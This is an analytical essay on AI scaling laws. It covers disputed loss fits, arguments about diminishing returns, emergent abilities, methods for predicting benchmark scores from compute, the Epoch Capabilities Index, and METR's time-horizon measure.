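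Fits that match the same training runs can give very different predictions for larger ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the rival fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the usual method hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. A curve that falls steeply to a high floor can look almost the same as one that falls gradually to a low floor until someone trains a much larger model.

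So the second decimal place in these forecasts means very little. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is better supported, because the corrected fit gives about the same ratio as the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Under all four fits, the next 10,000-fold step would remove only a fifth to a quarter as much loss as the last one. That estimate follows from the shape of the curve and is precise enough to support the argument for diminishing returns.

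### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, who later made the case that reinforcement learning scales poorly, had already made a similar case about pretraining. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, Ord starts from the famous graphs in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls along a straight line as compute grows. The line looks impressive because both axes are logarithmic. In fact, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, then

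compute ∝ accuracy^20

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that a million times more compute had halved the error once and that another such increase might halve it again, but that after that "probably it's game over". At that rate, the compute needed grows as about the 20th power of the factor by which the error falls, and computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when its demands grow that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord thinks that people would normally see such steep increases as a sign that things were going badly.

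The arithmetic is right for the 2020 law, but that law sets no floor on the loss. If it held from GPT-4's scale onwards, another 10,000-fold increase in compute would cut the loss from 1.84 to about 1.16, well below every estimate of the floor. With a floor, the total loss can't halve again however much compute is used, but the reducible loss (the part above the floor) halves every time compute grows about 100-fold, or 50-fold with the corrected constants. "A million times more compute to halve the error" is therefore misleading if "error" means the mistakes a better model could avoid.

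Ord thinks the law of Hoffmann and colleagues makes the outlook for scaling worse, because its graph of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. But a floor on the loss would produce that bend even if the avoidable error kept falling at a constant rate.

Ord also argues that better algorithms don't fix scaling's diminishing returns, because they reduce the compute needed for each level of quality by a constant factor, and the next level still takes many times more than the last. This is probably too pessimistic, since the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with scale, and some newer methods may share that property. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that enlarges the model during training. In runs of 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP, it gave a steeper scaling law than ordinary training. A run eight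 times larger than any of those matched the law's prediction, though it was still far smaller than 2e29 FLOP.

The essay's conclusion is milder than its title suggests. Ord accepts that progress has been impressive over time, and says that poor returns in measured quality could still be excellent returns in money. AI that replaced half of human labor would be worth an enormous amount of compute. But Ord argues, correctly, that the smooth lines on the graphs are not themselves evidence of efficient scaling.

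### Whether cheap models would catch up

If each increase in compute removes less loss than the one before, then a company with a huge budget should find it harder and harder to stay ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turn this into a model of two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on training, enough for about 1e20 FLOP. One increases its budget 3.57-fold every year. The other spends $1,000 every year and produces what they call "meek" models. Chips improve 1.4x a year and algorithms 2.8x for both of them, so effective compute grows 3.9x a year for the meek developer and 14x a year for the rich one. After t years, the difference between their losses is

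gap = 1070 × (3.9^t × 1e20)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × 1e20)^−0.155

The rich developer's lead grows at first, peaking at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By then it has removed most of its reducible loss and has little room to improve, while the meek developer is still improving. The lead falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. In the tenth year the rich developer uses more than 300,000 times as much compute as the meek one but has only a small advantage by this measure.

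On this view, a company that paid for a 2e29 FLOP training run would get a temporary lead. This assumes that better methods spread to every developer and help small runs as much as large ones. If companies keep their best methods secret, or if those methods work best in large runs, developers with smaller budgets would take longer to catch up.

Gundlach and colleagues also ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models is better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. Their formula reduces to

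tokens needed = 2.65 ÷ difference in loss

For the losses that the original constants give, the observer could tell GPT-2's scale from GPT-4's in about 6 tokens, and GPT-4's scale from 2e29 FLOP in about 24. Gundlach and colleagues take the rising number as a sign that models are becoming alike. But 24 tokens is only a sentence, so the difference would hardly be undetectable. (The observer sees the probabilities that each model gives to human text, which an ordinary user doesn't.)

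Their real-world evidence is mixed, and they call it inconclusive. The best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, the small ones seemed at best to be keeping pace and may have been falling behind. The researchers are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because it assumes that every model is learning to imitate the same fixed body of human text. That is a large exception, given how much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

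### What a small drop in loss can contain

A small drop in average loss can include a large improvement in a particular skill. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and acquiring it takes a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.0003. The 0.11 drop in loss between GPT-4's compute and 2e29 FLOP could include more than 350 such improvements.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate chunks, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used chunks first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the average loss, even though the model learns each chunk abruptly. Later improvements in loss are small because the remaining chunks are rarely used, but those chunks may still be important.

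The theory now has some support from larger experiments. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of data. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped quickly, and then stayed flat again. For many tokens this drop came early in training, and for progressively fewer it came later. The researchers could reconstruct most of the shape of the smooth overall loss curve from the timing of these drops alone. When they gave more weight to training text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

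The value of late improvements depends on which tokens the model gets better at predicting. If they are mostly typing errors and random names, the improvements have little value. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that they aren't. Starting a model with smaller random parameters lowered its average loss slightly, and most of the gain came from a minority of fairly hard tokens that the model could predict only by using the earlier context. The hardest tokens, which were mostly noise that no model could predict, improved less. This evidence is only suggestive because the change was in method rather than scale.

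Skills can also combine. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Arora and Goyal, in which lowering a model's loss makes it better both at individual skills and at using several together. If so, a modest gain on each skill could let the model use many new combinations. A blog post, *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, draws an analogy with people, whose achievements differ enormously although their brains differ less than twofold in volume. The analogy is weak, since brains also differ in ways unrelated to size.

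All this shows only that a small drop in loss could be valuable. A rare skill might be finding a gap in a mathematical proof or predicting the part numbers in an old catalog, and training on ordinary text rewards both equally.

### Fewer mistakes, longer tasks

Small gains can also add up over the course of a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that a model can finish with success rate s:

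length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement would look trivial, at less than one percentage point, but the model can do tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant throughout the task, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of these, with 32 billion parameters, was right less than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones.

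The models' errors were not independent. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. METR's results don't fit the simple formula either. Under that formula, a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate should be about three times its horizon at 80%, but for the best models of September 2026 the ratio was more than five.

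Factors other than training compute also affect how long a task a model can complete. When Sinha and colleagues asked reasoning models to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn, with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Grok 4 only 384, even though Grok 4 probably had about eight times as much training compute.

The example of 99% and 99.9% also leaves out how much more training compute the extra nine would take. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the error rate is proportional to the reducible loss. In that model, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. By the same rule, going from 99% to 99.9%, which divides the error rate by ten, would take about 3 million times as much, or about 400,000 times with the corrected constants. A 10,000-fold increase would let models complete tasks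 only four or five times as long.

That is much less than the earlier gain. The time horizon grew about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while the same reasoning predicts a factor of four or five. Either mistakes on the steps that matter fall much faster than the average loss, or most of the gain came from changes other than scale, such as training GPT-4 as an assistant, and probably both are true. The reply by Sinha and colleagues shows that small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot, but not that another 10,000-fold increase in compute would deliver a large enough gain.

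### Why loss alone cannot settle it

Loss is a good guide to which of two similar models is better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers trained 28 models with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tasks, whatever their size. But ranking models by loss doesn't show how much better one is than another, which depends on what users want from them.

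Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the meek models paper, now make this point about their own argument. They imagine two software engineers who could be using the same models. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each batch. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model eventually becomes almost as good for this engineer as an expensive one. The other engineer wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. Task length has no maximum, so the expensive model can stay ahead indefinitely.

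They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some mild conditions). In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still matters to someone who wants to beat other chess programs.

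A bounded measure can flatten while models keep improving, so its flattening doesn't prove that progress is ending. For example, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, and a model close to the top of a test has few points left to gain, however much it improves. An unbounded measure has no such ceiling, but it may still rise slowly.

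Pretraining loss also misses whatever a model gains after pretraining, such as GPT-4's large improvement on METR's tasks from better post-training and tools.

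## Whether test scores can be predicted from compute

A developer that wants to predict a model's score on a test usually does so in two steps. It first predicts the model's loss from its training compute, using a power law. Then it converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as

score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c

L is the loss, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. c is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is the difference between that score and the best possible one. A model whose loss equals l₀ scores halfway between guessing and the best possible score. b sets how steep the curve is, and it is negative because scores rise as the loss falls. Researchers often measure L on the test's own questions instead of on general text.

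Splitting the prediction in two also saves money. A training run produces only one finished model, but the developer can save copies along the way, each with its own loss and score. One run therefore supplies many points for the second curve, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out.

### Near chance and near the ceiling

An invented example shows where the second step goes wrong. Two tests each have 200 questions with four options. Some of the answer keys contain mistakes, so the best possible score is 95%. On both tests, a model's loss falls by a fifth each time its training compute grows tenfold. Test B is harder, and models reach the midpoint of its curve at a loss of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for Test A. (For both tests, a is 70 percentage points, b is −10 and c is 25%.)

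| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 1.60 | 25% | 25% |
| 1e22 | 1.28 | 27% | 25% |
| 1e23 | 1.02 | 41% | 26% |
| 1e24 | 0.82 | 73% | 32% |
| 1e25 | 0.66 | 89% | 51% |
| 1e26 | 0.52 | 93% | 73% |
| 1e27 | 0.42 | 94% | 85% |

A developer whose largest model was trained with 1e22 FLOP would see scores of about 25% on both tests. With 200 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score up or down by three points, so the developer couldn't tell that scores on Test A had started to rise. Yet a model trained with 1e25 FLOP scores 89% on one test and 51% on the other.

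The top of the curve is just as uninformative. Between 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP, the loss falls by a fifth, as it does with every tenfold increase in compute, but the score on Test A rises by only one point, which is less than the noise. A developer who didn't know about the faulty answer keys might also expect the score to rise another five points, which no model could achieve.

Test scores are most informative about the model in the middle of the curve, but that is also where small errors in the predicted loss change the predicted score the most. An error of 0.05 there shifts the predicted score by about 9 points. The example also makes forecasting easier by having the loss follow its power law exactly.

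### Are sudden jumps real?

Some test scores seem to jump from chance to a good result with little warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that made such jumps famous, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Under that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time gives a correct answer 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token it is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump when only complete answers are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language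 Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the published results with continuous measures. They accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues objected only to treating the jumps as unpredictable, not to strict scoring. Strict scoring matters to people who use a model to do their accounts, because they need every digit to be right. But if the accuracy per token is predictable, a forecaster can predict it first and then calculate how often the whole answer will be right.

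Some jumps remain even under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option during training, using MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. That probability also began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain point.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives a different reason for caution. The researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on number lengths not seen in training. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even with a continuous measure of error. For a task like this, a forecaster could at best give the odds that a run succeeds. Performance may still appear to change gradually when averaged over many runs, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*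 (2025) describes.

By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of models during a single training run. Much of this evidence comes from small models. The evidence shows that surprises can happen, but not how common they would be in a run of 2e29 FLOP.

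### The trouble with wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests have been hard to predict from compute, even though each question has a short answer and a known chance level. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked, for each question, how closely each way of scoring the answer followed training compute.

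On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of all possible text, had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When only the probabilities of the listed options were counted, the correct answer's share of their total had a correlation that high for only about 40% of the questions. Converting this share into right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

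Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.5%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct answer 3% and that wrong option 4%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the correct answer, but it now picks the wrong one on the test. To predict the score, forecasters also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which an ordinary scaling law doesn't cover.

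A continuous measure doesn't fix this. The researchers tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for all the options, and it followed compute no better than the correct answer's share of the probability did. This result qualifies the 2023 argument that continuous measures make progress predictable. Schaeffer and Koyejo worked on both papers.

These correlations are for single questions, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of them, so much of the noise should cancel out. An average over many tests is also easier to predict than a particular skill. An earlier study by Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks.

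### Predicting one test from others

Another difficulty is that developers differ in how much performance they get from each FLOP. Owen (2024) still used compute as the common measure when fitting S-shaped and straight-line laws to public models from several developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a measure that would account for these differences.

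They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores rose and fell together so closely that a single underlying quantity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three quantities accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main one rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In simplified form, the method is

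ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

score = σ(β × ability + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. The constants β and α depend only on the test.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with up to 8.4e22 FLOP and tried to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tests included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, all of which researchers had earlier called emergent. For the arithmetic tests they used even weaker models, since the usual ones already scored too high. The predictions were accurate, even when most of the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from raw compute were much less accurate.

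They also published their curves before newer models came out, which makes the result more convincing. Four months later, they checked 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still predicted their scores. In another test, they used the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's score on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

The method successfully predicted a test score for Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the original fit, but it did so from the model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. A developer who is only planning a model has no such scores and would have to estimate the model's ability from compute, with the first formula. The developer would also have to assume that its next models will turn compute into ability as efficiently as its last ones did.

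### How often the relationship holds

Even the link between loss and score is less regular than the formula suggests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined how scores changed as loss fell on 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, stayed flat for a long stretch before rising steeply, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

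The results also depended on choices that should not matter. To compare models trained on different datasets, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on the C4 dataset when researchers measured the loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, another test, followed a clean trend in one research project and an irregular one in another, partly because the two projects used different numbers of answer options.

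The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for the largest models. It counts breakthroughs as failures because they are hard to predict while scores are still flat, but a developer whose models are already on the steep part of the curve has more evidence to predict from. One project also found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but this apparent failure occurred because its models had too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared in a project with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques may overcome some of these problems.

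Work from 2026 has improved the methods, but irregular cases remain. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the S-shaped curve with a small neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far in training and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Because the method needs scores from a run that has already started, it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than to deciding whether to build a data center for one.

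*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. The best score is better suited to forecasting frontier models, since the average includes many models with poor data or little post-training. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Krajewski and colleagues, which found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. Forecasters would then not need to predict loss first, at least within one consistent series of models.

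Predicting test scores from compute seems to depend mainly on keeping training consistent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026), an overview, reports that models trained on the same data with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. Developers will almost certainly change their data by 2030, because a run of 2e29 FLOP would need so much more of it. Post-training can also change a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss.

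### What the scores of real models show

Models that companies have released provide a rougher test at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models' training compute with their scores on two hard benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions written for experts, and MATH Level 5, which has difficult competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rose by about 17 points, with much more noise.

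If the GPQA line started at 25% for 1e24 FLOP, it would reach about 89% at 2e29 FLOP and pass 100% soon afterwards. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight line describes only the middle of an S-shaped curve, which must flatten before long.

The slope also reflects factors other than compute. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 did better than older ones trained with the same compute. If the largest models also tend to be the newest, some of those 12 points per tenfold increase come from better methods. The comparison leaves out many of the strongest models of its time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

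OpenAI used much more compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 than GPT-4, but the amount is too uncertain for GPT-4.5 to be a good test of the trend. The trend implies a gain of about 16 points on GPQA if GPT-4.5 used 4e26 FLOP, but only about 6 if it used 6.4e25, the figure in Epoch AI's older list. A wide range of scores would therefore fit the trend.

OpenAI seems to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5 anyway. Josh You, who is outside the company, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Enthusiasts also had trouble seeing the improvement. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a blog post by a researcher, describes the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as one from great to really great. The researcher had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be more obvious.

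The usual reply is that OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that made o1 so much better. On this view, pretraining is the base for that later training, so judging GPT-4.5 by its own scores misses much of its value. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better with more pretraining compute. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are consistent with this. Dario Amodei has also said that the original reason for building larger models was that small ones weren't smart enough to benefit from training on human feedback.

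The reply is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. The blog post also argues that a fair comparison with GPT-4 should count effective compute, since methods improved in the two years between the models. This makes the problem worse for defenders of scaling, because GPT-4.5 should then have improved by more than its raw compute implies. At the post's assumed rate of 4x a year, better methods alone would have been equivalent to 16 times more compute.

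Both sides could be right about different things. A model can score about as well as its compute would suggest and still perform worse than a smaller model with better post-training, and customers care about which model can do their work.

A more recent case is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 on the testing company Artificial Analysis' own index, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series, which had come out more than seven months earlier. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind credited the model's above-trend score on an internal index to more compute and organizational investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's research from end to end, which would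 have been another possible explanation.

This is useful testimony because Google knows how much compute it used. But outsiders have no estimate of that figure, so they can't plot the model's score against its training compute. Argon also averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score, so some of Argon's improvement may come from inference compute.

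### Putting all models on one scale

Comparing models over many years is difficult because few tests are useful for both old and new ones. Before GPT-5 appeared, models had already come close to 100% on most of the benchmarks where GPT-3 scored well enough to be worth measuring. OpenAI's o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. GPT-3 and GPT-5 may have no informative test in common, but models from the years between share some tests with each. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which gives every AI model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty. The expected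 score is

score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

Epoch AI rescales the results so that guessing scores zero, then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores together. Only differences matter in the formula, so the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 150.

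For instance, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 130 would score 27% and a model at 150 would score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same steepness, the two models would score 88% and 98%. The gain of 46 percentage points on the harder test and the gain of 10 points near the top of the easier one both correspond to the same 20-point rise on the index. The index also has no maximum, so it doesn't flatten just because one test is nearly solved.

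By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Combining them into a single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that one quantity explains most of the differences between models.

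The single scale fails when people are included, because no single number can rank people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore proposes four separate skills. This matters for forecasts of usefulness because a model's index can rise without the model getting closer to people in every skill a job requires.

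Epoch AI calculates the index from test scores alone, so plotting it against compute avoids the circularity that arises when analysts estimate a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI's researchers have used the framework to measure how much less compute newer models need for the same ability, and their results agree with earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. A given amount of training compute therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed index score. For example, GPT-5, whose score is set at 150, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

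A forecast for 2030 would have to predict how the relationship between compute and test scores will change, as well as how much compute developers will use. The data are uneven because Epoch AI tests leading models first and has fewer results for models trained with less than 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI describes its method as "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks.

### How far 2e29 FLOP is from the evidence

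None of these methods has been tested on anything like a 10,000-fold increase in compute beyond GPT-4. The model with the most training compute that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters and about 2.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to roughly 1e23 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 2 million times as much compute. It would use 2.4 million times as much as the largest model to which Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves, and more than 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they used to check the curves.

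Errors in the two steps also compound. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that scaling laws that fit the same training runs can differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss. In the invented example, a tenfold error in compute changes the predicted score by about 20 points on the steep part of Test B's curve. The forecaster would also have to allow for any error in the S-shaped curve and for the effects of new data and new kinds of post-training.

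This uncertainty would matter little for many existing tests, because a model trained with 2e29 FLOP would probably score close to the maximum on any test where the models of 2026 already do well. But we can't infer much from that about how good the model would be. Tests that every current model fails would be more informative, but scores on them have not yet risen with compute, so nobody can tell whether they will start to rise at 1e28 FLOP, at 1e30 FLOP or never.

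Developers can update the forecast as they scale up. A run of 2e29 FLOP would probably follow runs of 1e28 and 5e28, each of which would add a point to the curves at a new scale. The last forecast would then extrapolate only fourfold, well within the range these methods have handled. But companies have to order chips and start building power plants years before they have the results of those intermediate runs.

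## What higher test scores say about real work

### The forecasts of 2025

In September 2025 Epoch AI extended the trend in the best scores on several benchmarks to forecast when AI would solve them. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in public software, and unit tests check the fix. RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems that take a person about eight hours, much like the take-home tests companies give job candidates. The answer to every FrontierMath question is a number or a simple expression. Epoch AI also thought AI might prove substantive new theorems on its own before 2030, but had no trend to extend because models had hardly started to improve at this.

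| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench solved in 2026 | About 95% by June 2026 | Right |
| RE-Bench solved in 2027 | A year still to run | Open |
| FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | 98% on the hardest tier by September 2026 | Slightly too cautious |
| Autonomous proofs plausible before 2030 | Several in 2026 | Right, with three years to spare |

The SWE-bench figure is for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and comes from a podcast, Ambient Advantage (2026), which gave 88.6% for the company's earlier Opus 4.8. Tech Jack Solutions collected press reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in an Epoch AI test in June. Three months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the model's launch page.

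*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a startup's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers by the third day. Days later, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written version runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI had not released it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came the same month.

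In mathematics, a high test score turned out to mean more than experts expected. Mathematicians had told Epoch AI that a model able to solve FrontierMath might assist them by sketching arguments, finding relevant results and formalizing proofs. Within months of solving the benchmark, AI was settling questions that the mathematicians had tried and failed to answer.

None of this took 2e29 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into the unreleased models, but three months on the largest data center of late 2026 would yield about 7e27 FLOP, a thirtieth of 2e29. AI proved famous theorems about four years before a 2e29 FLOP run might be possible. Raw training compute can't be the only measure of progress because it leaves out too much of what improved these models, including reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

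Epoch AI's forecasts did better because they extrapolated the trend in scores over time. That trend includes every cause of improvement, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of them, such as growth in compute, slowed down.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

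chance of success = σ(k × ln(h ÷ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, σ is the logistic function, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

A model's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and the model itself may take much more or less time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one run in MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, but this doesn't mean the model has a time horizon of 19 days.

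The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes and the doubling time at 218 days, or about seven months. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, compared with the five hours expected on that trend. The horizon had therefore doubled every four and a half months since o1. If that pace continued, it would reach one working month around the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the original trend.

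In September, the horizon was about 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about three hours at 80%. A curve through those two figures gives a rough estimate for higher success rates. The horizon would be a little over an hour at 90% and about four minutes at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation, because METR's tasks can't measure 99% reliability well, but it shows that a 16-hour horizon is little assurance to someone who needs the work to be right.

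The measure has other weaknesses. It needs tasks longer than the horizon, and long tasks are expensive because METR has to pay people to do them. The people METR times are skilled but usually new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would finish sooner. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and a result software can score, while much ordinary work has neither. The original paper warns that a model with an infinite time horizon would not be arbitrarily capable. It could complete tasks of any length, but only of the kinds people can do.

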